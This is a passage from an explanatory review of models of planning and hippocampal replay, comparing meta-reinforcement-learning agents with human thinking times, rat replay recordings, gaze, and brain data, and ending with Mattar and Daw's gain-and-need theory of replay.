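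The team ran the agents through the participants' episodes, making each agent repeat the person's moves but letting it run rollouts in between. At each new square, they recorded the probability that the agent would choose a rollout and correlated it with the person's thinking time there. They calculated the correlation separately for each person, so differences between fast and slow people can't explain it.

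| Predictor of a person's thinking time | Average correlation (r) | Approximate share of variation (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 0.272 | 7.4% |
| Agent's rollout probability | 0.186 | 3.5% |
| Rollout probability, with distance removed | 0.070 | 0.5% |
| Rollout probability, with distance and step within the trip removed | 0.026 | 0.07% |

The correlation of 0.186 is far above chance. When the team shuffled the thinking times, the average correlation was zero, with a standard error of 0.004. The agents tend to simulate where people hesitate, and they learned this from reward alone. However, the correlation doesn't show that people run rollouts, because any planning method that takes more work for longer routes would also produce longer pauses far from the goal.

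The number of squares to the goal predicts thinking time better than the agent does. Noise in single key presses keeps every predictor's score well below 1, but it can't fully explain the agent's low score, because distance reached 0.272 with the same noisy data. Distance only describes where people pause, though, while the agent also helps explain why they pause there, because simulations are more often worth the time they take when the goal is far away. Jensen and colleagues call this a normative explanation because it derives the pauses from what would earn the most reward.

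To control for distance to the goal, the team subtracted each person's average thinking time at a given distance from their individual times at that distance, and did the same with the agent's rollout probabilities. The remaining correlation was 0.070, so among squares equally far from the goal, people paused slightly longer where the agent was more likely to run a rollout. Distance can't explain this correlation, which makes it better evidence for the model than the raw correlation of 0.186.

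Part of the correlation arises because both people and agents pause longer before the first move of a trip, whatever the distance. In the preprint, removing this effect as well reduced the correlation to 0.026, with a standard error of 0.004. That is still reliably above zero, but it accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation in thinking time. Any effect of a particular maze's details, such as a junction where the right way is easy to miss, would have to appear in this remainder. The agents' thinking times thus resemble people's in being longer early in a trip and far from the goal, but in very little else. A different kind of planner, such as one that searches backwards from the goal, might show the same pattern, and these correlations don't test that because they compare the agent only with distance.

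People's thinking times also correlated with the agents' during the search for the goal, with a correlation of 0.098. Distance to the goal can't directly explain this, because nobody has found the goal yet. Jensen and colleagues propose that people, like the agents, start planning toward a guessed location once few candidates remain. Both did pause longer late in the search. According to the preprint, though, people's thinking times fell slightly over the first few squares, while the agents' did not.

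Nobody recorded brain activity in this experiment, so it can't connect the pauses to replay. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) provide part of the connection in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*. Before making a choice, people replayed possible future paths more strongly when planning was more beneficial. After seeing the outcome, their replay instead favoured paths they had recently visited less often, which the researchers interpret as preserving memories. The first result fits an agent that simulates when doing so is useful, but it comes from a different task and doesn't show that replay improved people's choices.

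### Rats in a maze with movable walls

For evidence about replay itself, Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings from a task much like their own. The recordings came from Widloski and Foster (2022), *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, which adapted the home-well experiment of Pfeiffer and Foster and added inner walls. The arena was 90 centimetres square and had nine wells for liquid chocolate. Before each session, the experimenters picked a new home well and put transparent barriers into six of twelve slots, which allowed 924 layouts. Some rats completed more than 90 sessions.

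Home trials again alternated with trials to a random well, called away trials. The rats learned each new home well within a few trials. The chocolate appeared 5 to 15 seconds after the rat finished drinking at the previous well, and on away trials a light then showed its location. Away trials are a useful control because the rat faces the same walls without knowing the goal.

Widloski and Foster recorded from four rats and analyzed 37 sessions from the three with enough recorded cells to study replay. They found about 150 replays per session. Replays that began while the rat was drinking at an away well ended at the home well more often than at other wells, and the rat was more likely to go home after such a replay. As in the older experiment, the replays followed the rat's coming path more closely than its past one.

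The new finding was that the replays went around the barriers. Widloski and Foster divided each replay into short steps and scored them, giving high scores to steps that ran alongside a nearby barrier and low scores to steps that crossed it. They then scored the same replays against the other 923 layouts. In 27 of the 31 sessions with barriers, the true layout scored higher than at least 95% of the alternatives.

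A shortage of place cells with patches near the barriers could have produced a similar result by hiding replays that crossed the barriers. Widloski and Foster therefore also measured the delay between activity representing one place and activity representing another. They included many events that did not qualify as replays, and found longer delays between places on opposite sides of a barrier. The replays adapted early in each session. They avoided barriers equally well in front of the rat and behind it, so they were probably not just a reaction to what the rat saw.

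Most place cells kept the same place fields when the barriers moved, so only their firing order during replay had to change for replay to follow the new routes. One would expect this if the hippocampus can quickly update a model of which places connect. An agent likewise needs a current world model to simulate a usable path.

### Walls and goals in the replays

Jensen and colleagues divided the arena into a five-by-five grid to make the data comparable with their agent's maze. They counted a sequence as a replay if it started on the rat's current square and included at least two moves to adjacent squares. They used only replays that occurred while the rat was at the previous well, before it set off, and excluded the first home trial of each session because the rat did not yet know where home was.

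They first tested whether replays avoided walls. For each session, they counted how often replays crossed a wall and compared this with the count for seven rotated or mirrored versions of the layout. Replays crossed the real walls less often (P < 0.001, meaning that fewer than one in a thousand random swaps of the real and control values gave a difference that large). Before home trials, replays also passed through the home well more often than through the other wells (P < 0.001). Before away trials, they showed no such preference for the goal.

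The agent's rollouts had both properties, but its accurate world model and goal-seeking policy made this almost certain in advance. The rats' replays could have lacked these properties, so finding them shows that the replays reflect current knowledge of the walls and the goal. A planner needs such knowledge, but other kinds of system could also produce these sequences.

Widloski and Foster demonstrated this for walls with a simulated network in which activity drifts from cell to cell. They weakened the connections between places separated by a new barrier but left some trace of the earlier connections. Most of the simulated replays avoided the new barrier and a few went through it, as in the rats, even though the network did not choose any actions. The replays in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* also adapted when the walls changed, once the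 model received information about the new barriers. Wall avoidance therefore supports the idea of an internal model, but it doesn't show whether the animal uses that model to plan.

### Does the rat follow a successful replay?

The next test is closer to the agent's main learned skill, which is to follow a simulated move more often when the simulation succeeds than when it fails. Jensen and colleagues called a replay successful if it reached the goal without crossing a wall, then checked whether its first step went in the same direction as the rat's next step.

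Before home trials, the two directions matched for 62.2% of successful replays and 40.3% of unsuccessful ones (P < 0.001). The unsuccessful replays, which served as the control group, reached some other well but not the home well. They were therefore similar in length and shape to the successful ones, so the comparison isn't simply between long, orderly replays and short or messy ones. When the control group also included replays that reached the home well on their way to another well, its match rate rose only to 43.3%. Before away trials, success made no significant difference (P = 0.129).

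As in Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment, however, the match could come from a decision the rat had already made. Suppose a rat can leave a well to the east or the west, home lies to the east, and the rat goes east on 80% of home trials whatever it replays. Every successful replay starts to the east, so 80% of them match the rat's next step. If replays to other wells start east half the time, only 50% of them match. The difference is large even though the replays have no influence on the rat's choice.

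The away trials don't solve this problem. They show that the match depends on the rat knowing the goal. But a rat that doesn't know the goal can't have decided to go there either, so in this example the difference would disappear on away trials too.

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a replay changed the rat's policy or reflected a policy that was already good. Unlike with the agent, they had no measurement of the rat's policy before the replay. The data therefore show that the rat's next step matches the first step of a failed replay less often, but not that the failed replay makes the rat less likely to take that step.

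They propose recording from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex at the same time to measure the missing quantity. According to their theory, prefrontal activity should shift toward the replayed move if the replayed path is better than expected, and away from it if the path is worse. A rat's intention to go home might explain why replay and choice agree, but it would not by itself predict a shift that follows each replay and depends on the replay's outcome. Disrupting replay is another way to separate the two explanations.

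Even without such a test, the distinction between successful and failed replays may help to resolve a disagreement about whether replay is planning. Jensen and colleagues point out in the preprint that forward replay matched the animal's next path in some experiments but often did not in others, and that these mismatches have been used as evidence against planning. If animals turn away from paths that work out badly in simulation, a planner's replays should sometimes differ from what it does next. This prediction could have failed, because success is defined only by the walls and the goal and so can't be adjusted to fit any result.

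Another limitation is that all 37 sessions come from only three rats, but the tests treat each session as a separate observation. According to the preprint, the same neurons were recorded in sessions on the same day, so the sessions are not fully independent.

### From one replay to the next

Jensen and colleagues addressed the problem of prior intention by looking at successive replays within a single stop. Each of the agent's rollouts tends to improve the policy that produces the next one. If rats use replay in the same way, later replays should succeed more often than earlier ones, even though the rat hasn't moved. If the rat's intention was complete before the first replay, the success rate should stay the same throughout the stop.

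The team selected stops at away wells in which the rat produced at least three replays before going home. They calculated how often the first, second and third replays reached home, and divided each figure by the corresponding average for the other wells. This corrects for general changes, such as later replays being longer and so more likely to reach any well. They also removed linear effects of time since arrival and time until departure, because Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry reported in 2017 that replay content changes during a stop.

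Home became increasingly over-represented from one replay to the next. To test this, the team shuffled the order of the replays within each stop 10,000 times. The rise from the first replay to the second was matched or exceeded in 6.8% of shuffles, and the rise from the first to the third in 0.9%, so only the rise to the third replay is significant at the usual 5% threshold. There was no rise before away trials.

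This is the best evidence in the reanalysis for the agent's mechanism, but how the stops were selected could also create a rise. The trained agent was less likely to run another rollout after a success. If rats behave similarly, the first two replays mostly failed in any series that continued to a third.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Let every replay have a 30% chance of success, so that nothing improves. After a success, the rat ends the series half the time, and after a failure it does so 20% of the time. Of all replays, 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% then succeed and lead to another replay, and 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% fail and lead to another. Among replays with a successor, the success rate is therefore

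$$\frac{0.15}{0.15 + 0.56} \approx 21\%.$$

In a series of at least three replays, the first and second are always followed by another, but the third may not be. Their success rates are 21%, 21% and 30%, which looks like learning.

For the agent, Jensen and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing two rollouts each time. They gave one to the agent and measured success only on the other, so the measured rollout could not affect whether the agent continued. Success still rose, but they could not run the same check with rats, and they offer two replies. First, the rats had to wait for the chocolate anyway, so they had little reason to stop replaying once they had found a route. Second, stopping after a success would itself fit a theory in which replay guides planning.

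The first reply makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out. The second is correct about planning in general, since an animal that stops once it has found a route is using the result of its replay. But the rise would then no longer be evidence that each replay improves the next one, which is the mechanism the agent is supposed to illustrate.

A fixed stopping rule like this one raises the third replay but leaves the first and second equal. The comparison between the first and second is therefore more informative, because a rise there would be harder to explain by stopping, but its P value is 0.068. The rise from the first to the third is clearly significant, but such a rule could produce it.

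Two other explanations remain possible even if stopping plays no role. The rat might decide gradually through some process outside the hippocampus, and its replays might reflect this process without contributing to it. The correction for time removes only the linear part of such a drift. Replay might also change over a series because cells that have just fired become less excitable, so later sequences take different paths.

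### Waiting times and the replays left out

The evidence on thinking times comes from humans, while the evidence on replay comes from rats. People paused longer when the goal was far away, as the agents did, but Jensen and colleagues found no correlation between a rat's distance from the goal and the time it spent at the previous well.

They attribute this to the task. The rats had to drink before they could leave, and the next chocolate was not available until 5 to 15 seconds later. A rat could plan during this time with almost no delay to its next reward, whereas every pause used up part of a human participant's 20-second episode. This explanation is reasonable, and the model would not predict carefully timed pauses when thinking causes no delay. But it means the rat data can't test the agent's most important learned ability, judging when a simulation is worth the delay.

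Rats may also plan partly while running. Jensen and colleagues suggest that replay could support longer plans when the animal stops, while theta sequences update those plans as it runs. If so, waiting time would reflect only part of the planning.

The reanalysis also excluded every replay that began away from the rat's position, because the agent can't produce such replays for comparison. This exclusion makes the rat data look more like the model than hippocampal activity as a whole does. A theory based on local forward replay also doesn't explain why the hippocampus produces other kinds of replay.

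The team replies that they chose to study local replay and do not rule out a role for other kinds in planning. Replay that runs backwards from the goal could even be more efficient where many paths lead forward from the start but few lead back from the goal. They also cite an earlier theory by Mattar and Nathaniel Daw, in which the most useful replays depict places the animal is likely to visit soon and improve its choices there. Local forward replay meets both conditions.

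Even the local replays may not all serve the same function. Jensen and colleagues identified them from the decoded path alone and did not separate those with sharp-wave ripples from those without. In their 2025 recordings, Widloski and Foster found that ripples occurred only when a replay depicted certain regions of the arena, regardless of where the rat was. They suggest that ripples mark a subset of replays linked to learning or novelty. Many neuroscientists think that ripples broadcast the content of replay to other brain areas. If so, only some of the replays in the reanalysis would have reached the prefrontal cortex, where, in the model, they must arrive to affect the next move.

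## Agents that also choose what to simulate

Jensen and colleagues' agent learns when to run a rollout, but its current policy determines where the rollout goes. People can be more selective, for example by checking one doubtful turn and ignoring the rest of the route. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) let a recurrent network choose what to examine as well. At each thinking step, their agent picks one option or state, incurs a small penalty and receives some information about it. The agent has to assemble a rollout from these separate steps because the designers no longer supply one as a ready-made action.

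Machine learning already had agents that chose what to simulate. The agent in Hamrick and colleagues' *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (2017) chose which computations to run and how many. Chen and colleagues connect such choices to a theory of efficient thinking and compare them with human gaze and with brain recordings from macaques and humans.

### Rational meta-reasoning and the information generator

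The theory is rational meta-reasoning, which treats thinking as a decision problem of its own. A computation is worth running if it is likely to improve the eventual decision by more than it costs. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states this formally as a metalevel Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- The states are the agent's possible beliefs.
- The actions are computations, plus the option to stop thinking.
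- A transition function gives the probability that a computation will change one belief into another.
- The reward is negative for every computation, because each has a cost. When the agent stops, it receives the expected utility of the best plan given its beliefs.

Finding the best policy for such a problem can take more computation than the policy saves. Chen and colleagues note that one of the theory's founders eventually abandoned it for this reason. Earlier models also represented beliefs as explicit symbols, which gave neuroscientists little idea what to look for in neural activity. Chen and colleagues instead used meta-reinforcement learning to train a network that approximates the best policy and forms its own representation of beliefs.

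Their network consists of gated recurrent units, like the maze agent. It can take physical actions, which change the world, or mental actions, which leave the world unchanged and return information at a cost. A mental action sends a query to a module called the information generator. The query might ask for the reward at a certain state, and the answer arrives as part of the network's next input. Training maximises the expected total reward, as for the maze agent, but the reward $r_t$ at each step now depends on the kind of action $a_t$:

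$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\,\text{cost}(a_t) & \text{if } a_t \text{ is a mental action,}\\ \text{utility}(a_t) & \text{if } a_t \text{ is a physical action.}\end{cases}$$

The maze agent loses only time when it runs a rollout, while Chen and colleagues' agent loses points, and the researchers set how many for each task. The maze agent also keeps only a summary of each rollout in memory, whereas Chen and colleagues' agent has a single hidden state that takes in every answer and has to retain whatever will matter later.

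As in the earlier models, the recurrent network represents the prefrontal cortex. The information generator represents whichever other brain region does the specialised work, such as the hippocampus when the work is simulating a future state.

### Three queries on a small tree

A small version of one of their tasks shows how an agent can decide what to examine. From the start, the agent can move to A or B. A leads to C or D, B leads to E or F, and the path ends there. Each state holds −8, −4, −2, −1, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, all equally likely, so an unseen state is worth 0 on average. Each query subtracts 0.24 points, as in the actual task. The following calculation looks only one query ahead.

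1. The agent queries A. If the reward is positive, it will go to A, and if it is negative, it will go to B. The query is therefore worth (1 + 2 + 4 + 8)/8 = 1.875 points on average, far more than its cost. Suppose the answer is +4.
2. The agent can now query B or look beyond A. Only a reward of +8 at B would change its plan, and that would gain 4 points, so querying B is worth 4/8 = 0.5. Querying C is worth 1.875, because the agent can take C if it is positive and D if it is not. It queries C, and the answer is −2.
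3. The plan is now to go to A and then D. Finding −4 at D would save 2 points by sending the agent to C instead, and finding −8 would save 6. Querying D is thus worth (2 + 6)/8 = 1, still more than querying B. The answer is +8.
4. The path through A and D is worth 12 points. A path through B could beat it only with +8 at both steps, which has a probability of about 3%. The possible gain of 4 points is then worth less than 0.12 on average, half the cost of a query, so the agent stops thinking and moves.

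The agent has used 0.72 points and has never examined B or anything beyond it. Its queries also follow best-first search, a standard algorithm that continues from the most promising state reached so far. Training rewards the network for querying as if it had done these calculations, although it doesn't carry them out explicitly.

### Snacks and gaze

Chen and colleagues trained separate agents for several tasks, each with existing data from people or macaques. Only the last task in the table has recordings that could involve the hippocampus.

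| Task | What a query returns | Data for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two or three snacks | A noisy sample of one snack's value | Human gaze |
| Choose between two options (two experiments) | A noisy sample of one option's value | Macaque orbitofrontal cortex |
| Plan a path through a tree | One state's reward and its links to other states | Human gaze |
| Judge an offer on a loop of objects | One object's features, and whether it scores or ends the path | Human magnetoencephalography, in the medial temporal lobe and prefrontal cortex |

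In the snack task, people rated 70 snacks and then made 100 choices while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, had already approximated the best way to divide attention in this task. They assumed that each moment of looking gives a noisy sample of a snack's value. More samples help only if they might change the choice, so it is worth looking at snacks whose value is still uncertain and at those competing for first place.

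When people and Chen and colleagues' agent shifted their attention, they tended to turn to a snack they had examined less so far. With three snacks, both at first looked at the worst one about as often as they would by chance, and then increasingly ignored it. The agent learned both habits from reward.

The 2021 model had the rules for updating beliefs built in, while the network had to learn them. With the spread of values and the noise that Chen and colleagues used, exact Bayesian updating moves the estimated value 28% of the way toward the first sample, 22% toward the second and 18% toward the third. The network's hidden state also moved in smaller steps as samples accumulated, and it ended up nearly the same whichever snack came first. A linear decoder could read each snack's estimated value and the certainty of that estimate from the hidden state almost perfectly.

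Chen and colleagues chose the costs by hand and set the entropy term in training partly to match the noise in the human and neural data, so the agent's overall randomness is not a finding. Its preference for uncertain and competitive snacks is better evidence because the researchers didn't program it.

### Alternating values in macaques

The next comparison uses recordings from *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex* (Rich and Wallis, 2016). While macaques chose between two pictures that predicted different rewards, activity in their orbitofrontal cortex alternated rapidly between representing the two pictures' values. The animals had to hold their gaze on a picture for some time to choose it, so where they looked wasn't a reliable sign of which option they were considering.

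The agent's hidden state also alternated, and the pattern resembled the macaques' in several ways. In both macaques and agents, the chosen option's value appeared more often than the other's. Both switched less often when the chosen option was more valuable (regression slopes of −0.21 for macaques and −0.62 for agents) and more often when the rejected option was more valuable (0.32 and 0.18). Both also switched more often before mistakes than before correct choices.

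The alternation itself is weak evidence for the model. Chen and colleagues trained their decoder during choices to report the value of whichever option the agent was attending to, whereas Rich and Wallis trained theirs on pictures that the macaques saw one at a time. An agent that attends to both options in turn will therefore almost inevitably produce alternating values in Chen and colleagues' decoder. They also chose penalties that would make the agent switch quickly. The way switching depends on value and accuracy is more informative because neither the decoder nor the penalties directly impose it.

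The agent also matched, less obviously, data from McGinty and Lupkin's 2023 experiment, in which macaques looked at two options in turn and pressed a lever to choose. Chen and colleagues found the direction in neural activity that distinguished high from low values of the first option. When the animal looked at the second option, this direction rotated, and the second option's value was encoded close to the first's original direction. The agent's hidden state did the same, although its designers had imposed only the order and duration of its samples. Both systems seem to move old information to a new direction so that new information can be encoded near the original one.

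These results support the model's account of the prefrontal side of the exchange. Neither experiment involved a path, so the results don't bear directly on replay.

### Planning a path with the eyes

For planning, Chen and colleagues used a task from *Revealing human planning strategies with eye-tracking* (Callaway, Yu and Mattar, 2024). Participants saw eleven states arranged in a circle, with arrows that formed a new tree on every trial. They had 15 seconds to collect as many points as possible by clicking from state to state. Each state's reward appeared only while the participant looked at that state. The analysis covered 2,585 trials by 28 people, who took the best path on 63% of trials.

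Before their first move, people looked at each state one step away 1.55 times on average, and at each of the deepest states 0.26 times. In 38% of shifts, they looked next at a child of the previous state, which is a state directly reachable from it. In 17% they looked at the previous state's sibling, the alternative at the same fork, and in 12% they looked back at its parent. All three kinds of shift were more common than expected by chance.

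A planner that only runs rollouts, like the maze agent, would never look at a sibling or a parent, because it simulates forward until it stops and then restarts from its current state.

Chen and colleagues' agent matches people better. Like people, it favoured states near the start and moved to children and siblings more often than chance. Only people returned to parents more often than chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that people sometimes have to backtrack explicitly, whereas the agent can avoid it.

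Callaway and colleagues tentatively propose that people look at states again to find their way through the tree, because they can't remember every branch they have left open. They found that looking again did not increase the influence of a state's reward on the choice. The agent's errors are consistent with a role for memory. When Chen and colleagues added noise to its hidden state, it more often repeated queries of states that had led to good outcomes.

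Best-first search is a closer description than rollouts, but the evidence that people use it here is mixed. The algorithm should favour states whose path has collected many points so far. Chen and colleagues found a small preference of this kind among the states that people could examine next for the first time. Each additional point along the path raised the probability of looking at a state by about 0.4 percentage points in people and 0.9 in agents. In two narrower tests, Callaway and colleagues had found no effect of earlier rewards on when people abandon a path or where they look instead. People also return to states they have already seen, which an algorithm with perfect memory would not need to do.

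Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) tested people in a related task that involved inspecting states with a computer mouse. They calculated that best-first search is nearly optimal in some environments but not in others, and found that people changed their strategy accordingly. An agent that learns its search from reward could in principle adapt in the same way, unlike one with built-in best-first search.

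### How the agent updates its plan

Chen and colleagues could observe how a single query changed the agent's preferences for each move, because these preferences can be read at every step. When a query returned a good reward for a state, the agent immediately became more inclined to go to that state and to the parent state that leads to it. Its preference for states further back along the path increased one step later, by a smaller amount.

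This resembles a value backup, the standard operation in reinforcement learning that passes the value of a state back to the states before it. In the small tree above, a full backup sets the value of A to its own reward plus the value of its better child:

$$Q(A) \leftarrow r(A) + \max\big(Q(C),\,Q(D)\big).$$

With +4 at A, −2 at C and +8 at D, this gives 12. If D had instead held −4, A would be worth only 4 − 2 = 2, since the agent would have to continue to C. The trained agent was more optimistic. It raised its preference for the parent after good news but did not lower it when both children were bad, roughly as if it used

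$$Q(A) \leftarrow r(A) + \max\big(0,\,Q(C),\,Q(D)\big),$$

which leaves A at 4. Chen and colleagues report that this shortcut had surprisingly little effect on the agent's behavior. It is a useful prediction about neural activity, because a brain that computes full backups and one that uses the shortcut would respond differently to a pair of bad outcomes. The human data in this task include only gaze and clicks, so they can't test it.

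Two restrictions on the agent limit what we can learn about planning from its search. The agent could query a state only after querying its parent, so forward search was built in rather than learned. Chen and colleagues argue that most models of human planning assume forward search, that people's gaze strongly reflects it, and that the agent could still return to old states or jump between branches. But the rule prevents the agent from planning backwards from a goal, so its search can't be compared with reverse replay from the goal. The agent also had to finish planning before its first move, whereas people could plan at any time within the 15 seconds.

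### Looking and thinking

Gaze is an imperfect measure of planning because people also look at things to gather information. The problem is serious in the tree task, where a person must look at a state to learn its reward even if all the planning happens afterwards. Callaway and colleagues reply that planning outside the laboratory also involves looking things up, as when someone plans a route on a map. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that information gathering plays a substantial part, but argue that the eye movements would be hard to explain without internal operations such as adding up the rewards along a path. Their argument is weaker than it first appears, because their evidence for this addition is the small preference described above.

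Their argument is stronger for choices between snacks. People recognise a familiar snack much faster than they choose one, yet they look back and forth between the options. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments in which gaze followed similar patterns when the items were no longer visible. People could look only at where the items had been, so looking could not give them new information about the items.

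They add that one abstraction, the information generator, describes both internal and external information well, which suggests that the two serve similar functions. That may be true of how a decision uses information, but it doesn't help establish where the information comes from, which is the question that matters for replay.

### Step-by-step simulation in the human brain

The remaining task avoids the problem of gaze because people had to imagine objects that were not on the screen. The data come from *Consolidation of Sequential Planning* (Vikbladh, Russek and Burgess, 2024), which used magnetoencephalography to measure the magnetic fields of brain activity from outside the head.

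Participants learned a loop of nine objects in a fixed order. Each object had a color and a category, such as a yellow vehicle or a red animal. Each offer named a starting object, a feature that earned points and a feature that ended the path. The participant had to go through the loop mentally from the starting object until the path ended, adding 2 points for each object with the rewarded feature and subtracting 1 for every other object. Accepting was correct if the total was positive. After training with fixed features, participants judged 81 offers without feedback, 72 of them new, and did so again a week later.

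If people think through the loop step by step, trials with neighbouring starting objects should produce the same brain activity at different times. Someone who starts at object 3 thinks of objects 3, 4 and 5, while someone who starts at object 2 thinks of 2, 3 and 4. The activity at one moment in the first trial should therefore resemble the activity one step later in the second. The researchers found this constant delay among participants whose choices suggested step-by-step planning.

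Chen and colleagues describe the signal as initially in the hippocampus and later also in the prefrontal cortex. The original abstract gives the first location less specifically, as the anterior medial temporal lobe, which contains the front of the hippocampus and neighbouring areas. A week later, planning had improved and the prefrontal signal was stronger.

*Consolidation of Sequential Experience Supports Flexible Model-Based Planning*, an earlier conference abstract (Vikbladh, Russek and Burgess, 2022), describes a related change in behaviour. Over a week, people came to rely less on stored sequences and more on knowledge of individual steps, which allowed them to adapt when the order of states changed.

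The agent for this task could query any of the nine objects, accept the offer or reject it. After training, it queried the next object in the loop 97% of the time. When Chen and colleagues compared its hidden states across trials that started from neighbouring objects, the best match shifted by one step, as it had in people.

The training conditions partly explain the 97%. During the first quarter of training, the agent paid a penalty for querying objects that were not on the path. The penalty began at 0.1, five times the usual deduction for a query, and fell gradually to zero. Chen and colleagues introduced it because the agent initially couldn't know which objects mattered. The agent continued to query in order for the remaining 7.5 million training episodes without the penalty, so the strategy was evidently worth keeping. But the researchers had guided the agent toward it, so the 97% doesn't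 show that reward for good decisions would have been enough to produce it.

Chen and colleagues also withheld the rules of each offer from the network, although human participants knew them. The information generator held the rules for which features scored and which ended the path, and the network could learn them only by querying objects. With nine starting objects and nine combinations of rules, the network could otherwise have memorised the answers to all 81 offers. They justify the restriction with the view that the prefrontal cortex learns general rules instead of storing answers for particular tasks. The task therefore shows how an agent simulates when it has to, but not that it would choose simulation over memory.

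An agent that queries the objects in order will show this shift in its hidden states almost automatically, because its input identifies the current object. Any system that represents the objects one after another would produce a similar shift. The agreement is therefore stronger evidence for step-by-step simulation in people than for this particular network.

The connection to replay is also uncertain because of the time scale. The human analysis covered the first three seconds of deliberation, many times the length of a rat's replay. A person's thoughts could move slowly around the loop with or without fast replay at each step. Wimmer and colleagues found rapid replay before human choices, but in a different task.

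### What the information generator leaves open

Chen and colleagues fixed in advance what the generator can compute and what it returns. They suggest training it together with the network, so that an agent could learn to simulate whole stretches of a route at once instead of individual states. For now, the part of the model that corresponds to the hippocampus returns one result per query. It doesn't produce sequences itself, and a path appears only in the order of the network's queries.

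Read literally, Chen and colleagues' model needs a new prefrontal signal for each simulated state, whereas in Jensen and colleagues' model one prefrontal signal produces a complete path. Recording from the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus simultaneously during single replays could distinguish the two models. Replay speed can't distinguish them, because a step in Chen and colleagues' model has no fixed duration. It corresponds to about 30 milliseconds in the first macaque comparison and about a second on the loop.

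Recent human recordings give more direct evidence about the hippocampus, though they don't test either network. Huang, Bisby and colleagues (2026), in *Human hippocampal theta–gamma coupling coordinates sequential planning during navigation*, used magnetoencephalography and found activity consistent with a code for upcoming locations. In this code, bursts of a fast rhythm represent successive places within each cycle of the slower theta rhythm. Theta sweeps in rats have a similar structure. He, Wang and colleagues, in *Human hippocampal ripples coordinate planning sequences and compositional representations in neocortex*, recorded from electrodes inside the hippocampus and cortex of 28 people with epilepsy as they solved LEGO-like puzzles. They link planning sequences to hippocampal ripples and to activity in the neocortex. Both models assume this kind of exchange between the two regions.

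## The view that replay prepares later behaviour instead of the next choice

In both network models, the agent uses a simulation to choose its next move, so the benefit is almost immediate. Reverse replay, remote replay and replay during sleep don't easily fit this pattern. Several theories explain them by benefits that come later. In some, replay corrects stored estimates of which actions lead to reward. In others, it keeps memories from being forgotten or confused with one another.

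### Gain and need

Mattar, who later co-wrote the recurrent network model, set out the best-known theory of replay as value learning with Daw in 2018. In their account, each step of a replay recalls one move and revises its stored value. If action $a$ in state $s$ brought reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the revision is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the animal expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

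An animal has far more memories than time to replay them. Mattar and Daw asked which single revision would add most to its future reward, and showed that the increase is a product of two terms, gain × need:

$$\text{Gain}(s,a) = \sum_b \big[\pi_{\text{new}}(b \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(b \mid s)\big]\,Q_{\text{new}}(s,b)$$

$$\text{Need}(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, P(S_{t+i} = s)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the policies before and after the revision. Gain is how much better the animal's choices in state $s$ would be after the revision. Need is the expected number of future visits to $s$, with later visits counting for less. As the 2025 paper *Exploring replay* emphasises, revising a value matters only if it changes the policy.

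An invented track with three places in a row, A, B and C, shows how this produces reverse replay. Food worth 8 points lies beyond C. At each place the agent can go on or turn into a side passage, which ends the trip without food. All stored values start at 0, and the agent picks at random between equal values. On its first trip it happens to reach the food, and this last step sets the value of going on from C to 8. The next trip will start at A. For simplicity, $\gamma = 1$ and only visits on that trip count. The need for each place is then the agent's chance of reaching it, which is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C.

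1. Replaying the move from B to C raises its value from 0 to 8. The agent would then always go on at B and expect 8 points, where its old policy would bring 4 on average. The gain is 4 and the priority 4 × 0.5 = 2. Replaying the move from A to B would achieve nothing yet, because the stored values at B are still 0. The agent replays B.
2. Now the move from A to B is worth 8 as well. The gain is again 4, and the priority is 4 × 1 = 4. The agent replays A.

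The replay has run from B to A, against the direction of travel, and carried the news about the food back to the start.

Before a run on a familiar track, need matters more. Suppose the agent stands at A and always moves forward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the needs of A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The agent's values are nearly right, so assume each revision brings the same small gain of 0.1. A then has the highest priority. The theory also allows a replay to continue forward. The longer sequence revises every move in it, so the gains are added together, and the need is that of the newest place. Adding B gives (0.1 + 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.18, more than the 0.1 for replaying A again, and adding C gives 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.243, so the sequence is A, B, C.

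Mattar and Daw gave simulated agents 20 steps of replay before each run and 20 after it. Forward sequences mostly came before the run, and reverse sequences mostly came after the reward. Diba and Buzsáki's recordings showed the same pattern, with 841 of 887 forward sequences before the run and 395 of 464 reverse sequences after it.

The gain term also explains why rats produce more reverse replay at the end of a track when experimenters enlarge the reward there, and less when they remove it. Forward replay hardly changes. In the theory, learning that a reward has vanished has no gain if the animal has no better option than running the track. An algorithm that replays after any surprise would produce more replay after both changes. Learning about a bad outcome does have a gain when the animal can avoid it, and rats that had received a shock at one end of a track replayed the path toward it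 and then stayed away. The effect of reward on reverse replay is reliable. In *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling* (2025), reverse replay at the end with the increased reward rose from 0.0033 to 0.0128 events per second in one group of rats on a familiar track.

### Changing a stored value and changing a hidden state

The maze agent's rollouts change only its hidden state, so their benefit ends with the episode. In Mattar and Daw's theory, a replay changes a stored value. They think the brain keeps these values in the connections from the cortex to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in learning from reward. If a replay revises the value of a move at B while a rat is eating at the end of the track, the change helps only when the rat next comes to B, which could be the following day.

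Under this theory, a replay can be useful even if it doesn't affect the next choice. But if the replayed move starts where the animal is standing, the revised value can change what the animal does next. Mattar and Daw treat planning before a choice as one case of a general operation.

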